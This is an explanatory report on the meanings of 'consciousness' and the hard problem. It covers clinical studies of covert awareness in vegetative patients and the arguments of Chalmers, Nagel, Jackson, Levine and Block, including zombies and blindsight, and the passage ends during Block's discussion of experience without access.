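# The hard problem of consciousness and the definition of "consciousness"

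## What does the word "consciousness" refer to?

Consciousness, in the loosest sense, is what a person loses in dreamless sleep and gets back on waking. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists all study it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) ranks it as arguably the central issue in theorising about the mind, yet there is no agreed theory of it. Much of the disagreement concerns what the philosopher David Chalmers in 1995 named the hard problem of consciousness: why does experience accompany the activity of a brain at all? Some think this is among the deepest questions there are. Others suspect that a good part of the trouble comes from the word, which English speakers use for several things that are easy to mix up:

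- The patient regained consciousness at noon.
- She became conscious of somebody standing behind her.
- His wish to leave was conscious, but his hope that someone would stop him was not.
- By the age of two the child was conscious of herself as one person among others.
- The drug lowered his level of consciousness.
- If lobsters are conscious, boiling hurts them.

### The senses of the word

When we say that a patient has regained consciousness, we are describing a condition of the whole person. The philosophers Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, call this creature consciousness, the condition of a person or other animal that is awake and responsive to what reaches its senses. Someone who is asleep, in a coma or under an anaesthetic lacks it. Explaining creature consciousness means explaining in biological terms how being awake differs from these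 other conditions, and brain scientists have made some progress on this.

When you become conscious of somebody behind you, your consciousness has an object, the person you are conscious of. Rosenthal and Weisberg call this transitive consciousness, a term borrowed from grammar. You can be conscious of something by seeing, hearing or touching it. You can also be conscious of it without sensing it, through a thought that places it in your immediate surroundings, as when you suddenly feel sure that someone has come in. An explanation of transitive consciousness has to cover both what makes a perception a perception of something and what makes a thought a thought about something.

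The sentence about the wish and the hope distinguishes conscious states of mind from unconscious ones. State consciousness is the property that conscious states have and unconscious ones lack, and most of the recent literature is about it. Theorists disagree over what the property is. Some hold that a state is conscious when its subject is aware of being in it. Others hold that a state is conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, which philosophers call access consciousness. Still others call a state conscious when being in it feels like something.

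In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block defines self-consciousness as having a concept of the self and being able to use it in thinking about oneself. This differs from the everyday sense of feeling awkward in company. Psychologists have tried to test for it with mirrors. In one set of experiments, they painted coloured spots on the foreheads and ears of anaesthetised apes and monkeys and watched what the animals did when they woke in front of a mirror. Chimpanzees between seven and fifteen years old usually tried to wipe the spot off. Monkeys did not, though a later experiment found that they could pass if the mark was striking enough. Human babies don't pass until the second half of their second year. The test may measure only an understanding of mirrors. Block argues that failing it doesn't rule out consciousness in the other senses, since a dog that takes its reflection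 for a stranger can still be in pain.

Doctors use two attributes to describe how conscious somebody is. In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026), a specialist in palliative care for patients with brain injuries, names them as arousal, which is wakefulness, and awareness. A patient in a coma has neither. The two can also occur separately, and a later part of this section discusses a condition in which they seem to.

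The lobster sentence is instead about whether the lobster feels anything. Anyone can see whether a lobster is awake, and it plainly reacts to hot water, but neither fact settles that question. Philosophers call the felt side of a mental state phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience. Block admits that he cannot define it without going in a circle, so he points to it with rough synonyms and with examples, such as the states we are in when we see, hear, smell, taste or have pains.

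Berger's *Kinds of Consciousness* lists seven senses of the word, counting introspective consciousness, which is attention to one's own states of mind, as a separate kind. According to Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, there is still no single agreed taxonomy after centuries of discussion, and many of the proposed distinctions cut across one another. The same term can also have different meanings. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, use "creature consciousness" for the capacity to be conscious at all, which people wonder whether insects, newborns and machines have. A sleeping woman has creature consciousness in this sense, but in Rosenthal and Weisberg's sense she lacks it until she wakes up. From here on, this report uses the term in Rosenthal and Weisberg's sense.

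Many writers use "sentience" in place of "consciousness", but it is ambiguous too. Fitch and colleagues find that it usually means phenomenal consciousness, but occasionally means something narrower, the ability to feel one's own states as good or bad. An animal that saw colours but never felt pleasure, pain or anything like them would be sentient in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* (2024), a legal study of laboratory-grown brain tissue, describes an even looser use, in which anything that responds to its surroundings is sentient, including plants. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a fish or a lump of brain tissue and still disagree about whether it is sentient.

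### How a conscious creature can have unconscious states

Creature consciousness belongs to an animal, and state consciousness belongs to particular perceptions, thoughts and feelings. An animal can be conscious without all of its mental states being conscious.

Masking experiments show how this works in people. An experimenter flashes a picture or a word on a screen and follows it, typically within 50 milliseconds, with a second image. The viewer reports seeing only the second. *Illuminating consciousness* (Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first image still affects what the viewer does afterwards, so the visual system must have registered it. The viewer was awake throughout and so had creature consciousness, but her perception of the masked picture was not a conscious state by the usual standard of report. On a strict reading of Rosenthal and Weisberg's definitions,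 she was even conscious *of* the picture through an unconscious perception, since perceiving a thing is a way of being conscious of it. This is consistent, though it sounds odd in ordinary English.

Rosenthal and Weisberg argue that if perceptions can occur unconsciously, a creature might be awake and responsive without having any conscious mental states. They suggest that lizards and frogs may be like this, as an illustration of what the concepts allow, without offering evidence about the animals. Some theorists disagree, holding that a creature is not fully awake unless at least some of its states are conscious. The dispute makes no difference for people in ordinary health, who are always in some conscious states when awake.

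Definitions of "consciousness" often mix up the word's different senses because the things they refer to usually occur together in healthy people. The philosopher John Searle, for example, defined consciousness as the subjective states of awareness that begin when one wakes in the morning and go on until one falls into a dreamless sleep, a coma or death. Block objects that this definition picks out too many things at once, because nearly all of them begin when a healthy adult wakes up. Brain damage can leave a person with some of them but not others.

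### The vegetative state

After a severe brain injury, some patients come out of a coma and open their eyes. They sleep and wake, and their eyes wander, but they show no sign at the bedside that they are aware of themselves or their surroundings, respond on purpose, or understand or produce language. Doctors call this the vegetative state, though many now prefer the less demeaning term "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome". Patients who show some sign of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes or sometimes obeying a command, are in a minimally conscious state.

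A vegetative patient is conscious in the sense of arousal, which doctors identify by open eyes and a cycle of sleep and waking. It is less clear whether the patient has what Rosenthal and Weisberg call creature consciousness, which requires both wakefulness and responsiveness, because the patient is awake but responds only by reflex. Awareness is harder to assess. Staff use a standard bedside examination, the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, to check whether the patient follows a moving object, reaches for the source of a painful stimulus, or obeys spoken commands. Passing this test is good evidence of transitive consciousness, but a patient who fails may be either unaware or unable to move.

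The philosophers Shea and Bayne (2010) point out in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* that doctors often describe the vegetative state as wakeful unconsciousness, which suggests that a vegetative patient is unconscious by definition. But the clinical criteria require only an absence of evidence of consciousness, so a patient can meet all of them and still have experiences. Bayne (2017) later raised the problem for the whole set of diagnoses, asking why the criteria are purely behavioural if the diagnoses are meant to capture differences in consciousness.

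The puzzle became urgent in 2006, when Adrian Owen and colleagues published a brain scan of a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a car accident. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, while playing her recorded instructions. Some trials told her to imagine playing tennis, and others told her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. After thirty seconds a recording told her to relax. The tennis instruction raised activity in a region that healthy people use to imagine movement, and the house instruction raised it in regions they use to imagine places. Shea and Bayne report that her pattern was indistinguishable from that of 34 healthy volunteers. Owen's team concluded that it "confirmed beyond any doubt that she was consciously aware of herself and her surroundings".

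That sentence combines several senses of the word. The scan is strong evidence of transitive consciousness, since she could hardly have carried out the instructions without hearing and understanding them. If she was following them on purpose, it is also evidence of access consciousness, because what she heard was guiding what she did. Whether she was aware of *herself* is less clear. Imagining a game of tennis does not obviously require a concept of the self, though picturing the rooms of her own home comes closer to requiring one. Rosenthal and Weisberg cite the same study as progress in explaining creature consciousness. Shea and Bayne read it as bearing on phenomenal consciousness, which can only be inferred from the scan.

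We usually learn that people are having experiences because they tell us, so one way to infer consciousness is from report. The neurologist Lionel Naccache, commenting on the study when it appeared, thought that report was the only proper test in humans and found the result not totally convincing. Shea and Bayne agree that the woman reported nothing, but reply that we readily ascribe experience to babies and animals that cannot report either. They put more weight on the fact that she seems to have acted intentionally, since intentional action looks like a good marker of consciousness.

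Two critical commentaries suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off her brain activity automatically, without any intention on her part. Shea and Bayne find this unlikely because words processed unconsciously have effects lasting well under a second, while her activity lasted thirty seconds. A healthy volunteer who heard "The man played tennis" also showed no such response. They concede that the timing might differ in a badly damaged brain. Klein's *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (2017) raises a subtler doubt. It compares these patients to people with severe akinetic mutism, who cannot form and maintain intentions to act but can do quite complex things when prompted. Klein thinks the scanned patients are probably conscious, but does not base this on their acting intentionally.

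A patient who could answer questions would give stronger evidence of consciousness. Shea and Bayne wrote that if a patient correctly answered a range of biographical questions using imagery in the scanner, the patient's consciousness would be beyond reasonable doubt. In a study of 54 patients published in 2010, one patient answered such questions by imagining a movement or a place to mean yes or no. It is very hard to deny that this patient had access consciousness, and most people would say the patient had experience too, for the same reasons they attribute it to anyone they talk to.

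### What the scans count

Such patients are not rare. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled records of 353 adults with severe brain injuries from six centres in several countries. Each patient had a bedside examination and, within a week of it, a test of command-following using fMRI, electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), or both. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in the brain test.

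The 241 patients behind that quarter include 101 who already showed signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of these, 32 responded. Of the 140 in a coma or a vegetative state, 28 (20%) responded. Writers often quote the quarter as the share of vegetative patients who are secretly conscious, and Hawkins gives it as "up to" one in four of them. Earlier pooled analyses put the figure for vegetative patients at 14–17%. The rate among the 241 also ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, and the patients were a convenience sample, so none of these percentages is a safe estimate for hospitals in general.

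A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Bodien and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, and it detected only 43 of them (38%). The tasks require minutes of steady attention and memory, and the analysis is deliberately strict to avoid false positives. Agreement between fMRI and EEG was barely better than chance. Hawkins describes a patient who showed no response in such a scan, later recovered, and said that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

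The 2024 study shows how far the vocabulary lags behind the findings. It classes coma and the vegetative state together as "unconscious", so its results describe the same 28 people both as unconscious and as carrying out a mental task on request. These descriptions don't contradict each other, because "unconscious" here summarises bedside behaviour, but a family reading the chart would not know that.

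Specialists have had trouble even naming these patients. *What names for covert awareness?* (Schnakers, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports 25 different names across 161 papers, and about a third of the papers that used a name used several interchangeably. In the final round of a later expert survey, reported in *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025), 83% agreed with the name "covert awareness", 66% with "covert consciousness" and 34% with "covert cognition". The definition the experts settled on refers to patients who may be able to use their remaining cognitive abilities to follow commands or communicate by changing their own brain activity, and it does not mention how anything feels to them.

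Families mostly want to know whether patients can hear them, are in pain or are suffering, questions Hawkins hears again and again. The tennis task does not answer them directly. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* (2014), a research plan on the ethics of these scans, credits patients who succeed at the task with hearing, speech processing, short-term memory and rudimentary executive control, but treats whether they are sentient as a further question. It proposes to investigate sentience by studying brain anatomy and bodily signs such as a raised heart rate, and by asking patients who can communicate. Hawkins advises presuming consciousness whatever the scan finds, because wrongly denying a patient's suffering is worse than wrongly assuming it. This is a moral judgement about how to act under uncertainty, and clinical tests do not remove the need for it.

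### Experience, function and the physical

The gap between the clinician's tests and the family's question is a small version of one that philosophers argue about. Following their argument requires three ideas.

The usual way to point to experience comes from Thomas Nagel's essay *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). Nagel held that a creature has conscious mental states if and only if "there is something that it is ..." that creature. The phrase refers to how things are for the creature itself, and doesn't ask for a comparison as in "What is Lisbon like? A bit like San Francisco". For example, there is something it is like for you to have a toothache, but presumably not for the tooth. Rosenthal and Weisberg caution that people use "what it's like" in several ways in everyday speech, and that the ordinary phrase does not by itself imply that science cannot explain experience.

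A functional explanation accounts for something by what it does. The function of a smoke alarm, for example, is to make a noise when smoke gets in. Once an engineer has described how smoke particles disturb a sensor, and how the sensor switches on a buzzer, there is nothing left to explain about its being a smoke alarm. Much of the mind seems explainable in the same way. To explain how a person tells red from green, or reports what she sees, we describe a mechanism that does it. An Open University course notes that the description can be in terms of nerve cells or, more abstractly, in terms of computation. In a computational description the material matters little, since the same computer can run on electricity or water pressure. Nagel argued that experience does not fit this pattern, because every functional account of the mind then available was logically compatible with there being no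 experience at all.

Physicalism is the view that everything concrete is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. If it is true, an exact physical copy of you in an exact copy of your surroundings would have the same experiences as you. Murray and colleagues call physicalism the dominant scientific view and list three rivals: dualism (mind and body are distinct), idealism (the world exists within consciousness), and dual-aspect monism (mind and matter are two sides of one reality). They describe physicalism as the claim that physical processes in the brain can explain consciousness. This is slightly different, because someone can believe that a pain is a process in the brain and still doubt that anyone will ever see why that process should hurt. A physicalist can also reject functional explanations of experience on the grounds that the biological material matters as well as its function,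 a possibility Block wants to keep open.

### Is the sense clear, or only familiar?

Not every sense of "consciousness" raises a hard problem. Wakefulness, command-following and the ability to report what one sees are things that organisms do, and scientists know what kind of explanation they are looking for. The dispute is about whether "consciousness" in the sense of experience has a clear meaning and refers to something very hard to explain, or only seems clear because people accept the same examples.

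Chalmers answers that experience is real and familiar, and that even a complete account of the brain's functions would leave it unexplained. A posteriori physicalists reply that experiences are physical states, and that there seems to be a gap only because of the special way we think about our own experiences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a thorough enough description of what a mental state does would leave nothing to explain. Rosenthal and Weisberg trace the hard problem to a definition of consciousness that rules out any explanation in other terms before research begins. Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists and try to explain why people are so sure that it does. Some suspect that these philosophers are partly talking past one another, or that the word "consciousness" is too unsettled for every question about who or what is conscious to have an answer.

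## What exactly is the hard problem?

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, set the hard problem apart from several others that also go by the name of consciousness. He called those the easy problems, and they ask how to explain:

- the ability to tell things apart, categorise them and react to them
- the integration of information in a cognitive system
- the ability to report one's mental states
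- how a system gets access to what is going on inside it
- how attention settles on one thing and not another
- how we control what we do on purpose
- how being awake differs from being asleep.

Chalmers calls these problems "easy" because we already know what an answer would look like, though he expects the details to take a century or two of difficult experimental work. Reportability, for example, is just a system's capacity to report its internal states, so scientists will have explained it once they find the mechanism that retrieves the information and turns it into speech. Someone who replied "you've explained how the brain produces the reports, but not why its states are reportable" would have misunderstood the word "reportable." Similarly, a gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on, so showing how DNA does this explains the gene.

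Even if scientists explained everything on the list, Chalmers thinks a further question may remain: "Why is the performance of these functions accompanied by experience?" When light of a certain wavelength reaches your eye, your visual system registers it, classifies it and lets you say "red". The hard problem is why the light also looks like something to you. Someone who asks this after hearing a full explanation of the functions does not seem to have misunderstood any word.

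### The argument in steps

By a function Chalmers means any causal role that something plays in producing behaviour, whether or not anyone designed it for that role. His argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The easy problems ask how a system performs certain functions.
2. Specifying a mechanism that performs a function explains how the system performs it.
3. "Experience" does not mean the performance of any function.
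4. So an explanation of all the functions leaves open why experience accompanies them.

The third premise depends on what "consciousness" means. If the word means wakefulness or the ability to report, the premise is false and there is no hard problem. If it means how a mental state feels, Chalmers thinks the premise is plainly true, and his evidence is the contrast with the gene. That evidence is a judgement about a concept, so no brain scan could confirm or refute it. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers concedes that he cannot prove there is a further problem and that his case rests on intuition at some point. He adds that informal surveys favour his view by two or three to one, which shows at most that the intuition is common. Functionalists, who hold that mental states consist in their causal roles, reject the premise. A later section discusses whether the premise owes its appeal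 to a loaded definition.

Polger (2014), in *Review of David J. Chalmers, Constructing the World*, notes that Chalmers's own version of the hard problem relies on particular views about explanation, reduction and the meaning of concepts. Polger doubts that the version that became famous is quite the one Chalmers had in mind.

Chalmers allows that experience may do something useful, and that research on some function might happen to supply the insight that explains experience. He denies only that we can know in advance that explaining a function will explain experience too.

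Chalmers applies the argument to two theories of the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness depends on groups of nerve cells firing in step, 35 to 75 times a second. This rhythm might bind together information that the brain handles separately, such as an object's colour and its shape. Even if they are right about the binding, we can still ask why bound information should feel like anything. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the contents of consciousness are those in a "global workspace", a kind of shared blackboard from which information reaches many specialised processes at once. The same question arises about why information in the workspace should feel like anything. Chalmers makes the same complaint about theories that appeal to quantum mechanics. He puts their attraction down to a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", the idea that because consciousness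 and quantum mechanics are both puzzling, they may have one source.

### "Consciousness" and "awareness"

Chalmers recommends keeping the word "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for the functional phenomena. He objects to writers who open a paper with the mystery of subjective feeling, present a theory of reportability or attention, and then conclude that consciousness is tractable. Having two words would let readers see the change of subject. Baars's theory would be called a promising theory of awareness, and readers would not mistake it for a theory of experience.

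This choice of words also has a drawback. Someone who thinks that having an experience is just having information available in the right way now has to say that consciousness is awareness, which sounds like a confusion of two things. But two words can refer to one thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do, so the vocabulary makes the third premise feel natural without giving any reason to believe it. Other writers have not settled on this vocabulary. Clinicians, as the last section described, use "awareness" for what a vegetative patient seems to lack, and families who ask about awareness usually want to know about experience.

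Later in the same paper, Chalmers narrows the meaning of "awareness" to information that is directly available for the control of behaviour, which is close to access consciousness, and says that in ordinary life we find awareness wherever we find consciousness. The two also have matching structures. The colours we experience vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and intensity), and the visual system analyses light along three axes. This match lets neuroscience explain the similarities and differences between our colour experiences, but only if we take for granted that we have experiences at all.

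### Earlier versions

Philosophers had raised similar worries long before 1995. In *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagined a thinking, feeling, perceiving machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something simple, without parts. According to Duncan's *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, some commentators think the argument rests on the impossibility of explaining perception mechanically, while others think it rests on the unity of the perceiving subject.

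Leibniz's mill argument is broader than the hard problem because it concerns all perception, and he believed that we have perceptions we are not aware of, for example in a faint. If the argument works, it also works against a mechanical account of unconscious perception, which Chalmers would count among the easy problems. The thought experiment is also weaker than it looks, since a visitor to an enlarged pocket calculator would see only moving charges, yet an engineer can explain how it adds.

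Nagel's version of the problem concerns point of view. In *What is it like to be a bat?* he observes that science usually advances by leaving the human viewpoint behind. A Martian without sight could understand lightning, because physics describes it by properties that many kinds of observer can detect and leaves out how the flash looks. But to explain experience, we have to explain how things are from the subject's viewpoint, so leaving that viewpoint behind takes us further from what we want to explain. We could know all about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like for the bat.

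Nagel did not conclude that physicalism is false. He thought we had some reason to believe that sensations are physical processes, but no idea how they could be. He compared us to someone who knows nothing of metamorphosis, locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, and weeks later finds a butterfly inside. She has good reason to think that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but doesn't understand how.

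Frank Jackson drew a bolder conclusion. Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, first imagines Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. We could learn everything physical about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what the extra colour is like. Jackson then introduces Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned from a black-and-white television everything physical there is to know about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out this knowledge argument as follows:

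1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Even so, there are things about other people that she has yet to find out, since she learns one of them when she leaves the room.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical story omits.

The premises concern other people because, while Mary was in the room, there were no facts about her own experience of red. A physicalist can therefore agree that she learns such facts once she has the experience. Facts about her neighbours' experiences are a problem for the physicalist because they held all along.

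David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains an ability but learns no new fact. She can now imagine and remember seeing red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle acquires a skill. Jackson answered by imagining that Mary recalls a lecture on whether we can know other minds, and begins to wonder whether she really has learned what tomatoes look like to other people. Her abilities stay the same throughout, he argued, so she must be wondering about a fact. The reply has some force, but Jackson admitted that he could not prove his second premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, he changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism.

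The phrase "explanatory gap" comes from Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, who compares two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre).

We ordinarily think of heat as whatever makes mercury expand, makes some gases rise and gives us sensations of warmth. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could do these things, so nothing about heat itself remains to be understood. By contrast, the claim that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibers may explain how an injury makes us pull away, but it does not explain why the firing feels like pain rather than like something else, or like nothing.

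Levine argues against treating experience as a basic fact with no deeper explanation. We expect such facts at the bottom level of physics. Nobody derives the strength of gravity from deeper laws, for example, and few people find that troubling. But experience, as far as we know, appears only in highly organised systems, and it would be odd for a basic fact to first appear there.

The gap also makes it hard to know which physical account of pain is true. Suppose we meet aliens who behave just as we do when hurt, but whose nervous systems run on fluid and valves. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens don't feel it, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of certain valves. Levine can't see what evidence could settle this unless we knew what about C-fibres makes their firing hurt.

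Levine said explicitly that none of this shows materialism (his word for physicalism) to be false. He was recasting an argument by Saul Kripke, who had concluded that statements identifying pains with brain states must be false. Levine kept the intuition behind Kripke's argument but used it only to draw a conclusion about what we can understand.

### The zombie argument

A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a human being that has no experience. It walks, talks and complains of toothache as you do, but there is nothing it is like to be it. Robert Kirk introduced the idea under this name in 1974 in an argument against physicalism. Sepetyi (2021) recounts that the argument drew little attention until Chalmers revived it in *The Conscious Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* gives its core in three lines, and two more take it to its target:

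1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. So zombies are possible.
4. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not by themselves settle the facts about experience, and physicalism is false.
5. So physicalism is false.

"Possible" here includes things that the laws of nature rule out. Chalmers does not believe that nature could produce a zombie. He even argues that a silicon copy of your brain with the same fine-grained organisation would, by natural law, have the same experiences as you. But he claims that this law is something over and above the physical facts. Chalmers (2015), in *The hard problem of consciousness*, borrows an image from Kripke and asks whether God, after creating every particle and putting it in its place, would have had more work to do before anyone felt anything. A physicalist must answer that no more work was needed.

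The argument depends on what "conceivable" means. Someone who knows little geometry can understand the claim that a circle's circumference divided by its diameter is a fraction of two whole numbers, but the claim cannot be true, so conceivability in this loose sense does not establish possibility. Defenders therefore use a stricter sense, in which something is conceivable only if no amount of pure reasoning could rule it out. This makes it more plausible that whatever is conceivable is possible, but harder to establish that zombies are conceivable, since their description might contain an unnoticed contradiction. Dennett thought that people who find zombies conceivable have not imagined them thoroughly enough. Kirk himself now argues against their conceivability. Many a posteriori physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible.

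Such physicalists can still accept the hard problem. In a 2015 essay, Chalmers poses the problem as the question of why we are not zombies. If everything in physics and neuroscience is consistent with our being zombies, then physics and neuroscience alone do not explain why we aren't. This argument needs only the first premise. The second premise, which these physicalists reject, is needed to move from a claim about what we can explain to a claim about what exists. *The Conscious Mind* makes these two arguments in separate chapters, first that reductive explanation of consciousness fails and then that materialism is false.

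### Three claims that sound alike

People often use "the hard problem" for any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that we currently have no explanation of experience. The second is that an explanation of the usual kind, by mechanisms and functions, could never be enough. The third is that experience is not physical.

| | No explanation now | Usual kind can never suffice | Not physical |
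|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalists who expect brain science to explain experience | Yes | No | No |
| Nagel in 1974 | Yes | Yes, for existing models; a new one might work | Does not follow |
| Levine in 1983 | Yes | Yes, unless someone dissolves the intuition | Does not follow |
| A posteriori physicalists | Yes | Largely yes | No |
| Jackson in the 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

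Dennett does not fit in the table, because he denied that there is anything left to explain once we have explained the functions. The entry for a posteriori physicalists follows Chalmers, who argues that their position still concedes an explanatory gap. Colin McGinn argues that the human mind is not equipped to solve the problem, which does not imply that experience is non-physical.

Someone who accepts all three claims can still look for a theory of consciousness. Chalmers points out that when nineteenth-century physicists failed to explain electromagnetism mechanically, they added electric charge to the list of basic things and looked for its laws. He proposes doing the same with experience, and calls the resulting view naturalistic dualism. Such a theory would not explain why there is experience at all, just as physics doesn't explain why there is matter.

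The usual case for optimism about the hard problem is that science has solved such mysteries before. Vitalists once held that no physical process could account for life, and biochemistry proved them wrong. Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform the functions of living things, such as reproduction, and assumed that these functions were what needed explaining. Once biochemists found the mechanisms, there was nothing left to doubt. Chalmers does not doubt that physical mechanisms can perform the functions associated with consciousness, so finding them would not answer his question. This is a good reply if "experience" doesn't mean the performance of a function. Anyone who rejects that premise can regard the hard problem as a repeat of the vitalists' mistake.

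## Are experience and access two different things?

Chalmers's argument works only if "experience" does not mean performing some function. In the same year, Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that we constantly mix up an experiential concept and a functional one because we use the word "consciousness" for both. He calls consciousness a mongrel concept because the word stands for several different things, but we treat them as one. We then establish something about one kind of consciousness and apply the conclusion to another without noticing.

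Block finds the same mistake in the history of science. Aristotle used "velocity" for both average velocity and velocity at an instant, and got into difficulties because he did not distinguish them. Seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence used a single expression, roughly "degree of heat", for both temperature and heat. When they ranked heat sources by whether they could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B, but when they ranked them by how much ice they could melt in a given time, B came out hotter than A. A red-hot needle, for example, melts paraffin and a bath of lukewarm water does not, but the bath melts far more ice. More careful measurement would not have settled which source was hotter, because the Florentines needed separate words for temperature and heat.

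The two senses of "velocity" are easy to keep apart once someone has explained them. The two senses of "consciousness" are harder to separate, because we can also think and talk about nearly every experience we notice. Some would say that the word names a loose cluster of features rather than being ambiguous, just as "religion" covers things that share most of a list (gods, rituals, a moral code) with no single item required. Block prefers to call it ambiguous because people confuse the features with each other, and because some uses pick out only one of them. For example, someone who wonders whether a robot that processes information exactly as we do might still lack consciousness is wondering only about experience.

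### What access is

Block counts a state as access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. If you see that the kettle is boiling, for instance, you can infer that somebody is at home, switch the kettle off, or mention it. The speech condition isn't necessary, since Block wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, but what people say is usually the best practical guide to whether a state is access conscious.

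Access depends on what the rest of the system can do with a mental state's content, so a state can gain or lose it. Block compares it to his car, which is accessible to him now but won't be when his wife has it. The feel of pain is different, because every pain must have it. Block also holds that experience is not a functional property of any kind. Functionalists reject this, but he points out that they can still accept most of what he says about confusing experience with access.

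### What blindsight patients cannot do

Damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, typically leaves a person blind in part of the visual field. If an experimenter flashes something there and asks what the patient saw, the patient says "nothing". Yet some patients can reliably guess where it was, whether it moved, or whether a grid of lines was horizontal or vertical. When they reach for an object they say they cannot see, they shape their hands to fit it. Researchers first noticed this in 1973 and call it blindsight.

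Patients do this only when someone prompts them, and usually only when choosing from a few options. The psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. (Block allows him some poetic licence, since these patients probably can't make out a glass.) Marcel and several others drew a conclusion about what consciousness is for:

1. The patient is not conscious of the glass.
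2. The patient's brain has information about the glass, but the patient does not use it in reasoning, speech or deciding what to do.
3. So the function of consciousness is to make information available for these uses.

Block calls this a fallacy, because "conscious" can mean two things. If it means "access conscious", the conclusion is true but trivial, since it amounts to saying that access makes information accessible. If it means that the patient experiences the glass, the conclusion is interesting but doesn't follow. The patient lacks access as well as experience, and the lack of access is enough to explain why the hand doesn't move.

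One can propose without fallacy that patients lack access *because* the experience is missing, which Block calls a bold hypothesis. But access might instead produce experience, or something else might produce both, and people who treat the two concepts as one don't see that they have to choose among these explanations. This all assumes that patients are right when they say they see nothing. If they do have faint visual experiences in the blind field, as some researchers think, only access is missing, and we learn even less from the case about what experience is for.

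Searle made a similar inference from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's descriptions of epileptic patients who went on walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but mechanically and without being able to make new decisions. Searle took them to be totally unconscious and concluded that consciousness gives behaviour its flexibility and creativity. Block objects that Penfield describes failures of planning and decision but gives no reason to think that a patient walking through a crowd has no experience of the people he avoids. Elsewhere, Searle wrote that a driver who was totally unconscious of the road would crash, which contradicts his account of the epileptic who drives home unless "unconscious" has changed its meaning.

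### The superblindsighter

Block imagines a blindsight patient to show that access without experience at least makes sense. This "superblindsighter" has learned to prompt himself to guess what is in his blind field, so he can report a horizontal line there without being asked and without seeing it. The knowledge just comes to him, as some people just know what time it is. He can reason from it, act on it and report it, so the content of his visual state is access conscious. But he says there is nothing it is like to be in that state, unlike seeing a line in the healthy part of his visual field. His thought that there is a line may well feel like something, but Block's claim is about the visual state that produces the thought.

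Block could find no such patient. Helen, a monkey who had lost almost all her visual cortex, sometimes acted without prompting as if she could see, but the remaining cortex may have let her see. A patient called GY sometimes knew that something was there while claiming to see nothing, but seemed to have some kind of sensation. Block takes the absence of real cases as a sign that experience and access are closely connected in actual brains.

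Dennett replied that states differ only in how rich their content is and how much influence they have, and that Block inflates these differences of degree into a difference of kind (quoted in Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025, *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*). The superblindsighter knows about only one line, far less than he would learn by sight. Suppose he also knew, without prompting and from moment to moment, the colour, texture and distance of everything in his blind field. Someone on Dennett's side will say that he now sees. Block can reply that he might know all of this and still not see, so the thought experiment ends in the same clash of intuitions as the zombie argument.

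### Seeing more than one can report

The opposite case, experience without access, seems closer to everyday life. In Block's example, you are deep in conversation when you realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. He thinks you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. An opponent can answer that your ears and brain registered the noise without your experiencing it. Introspection can't easily settle this, because you look back on the morning only after you have gained access.

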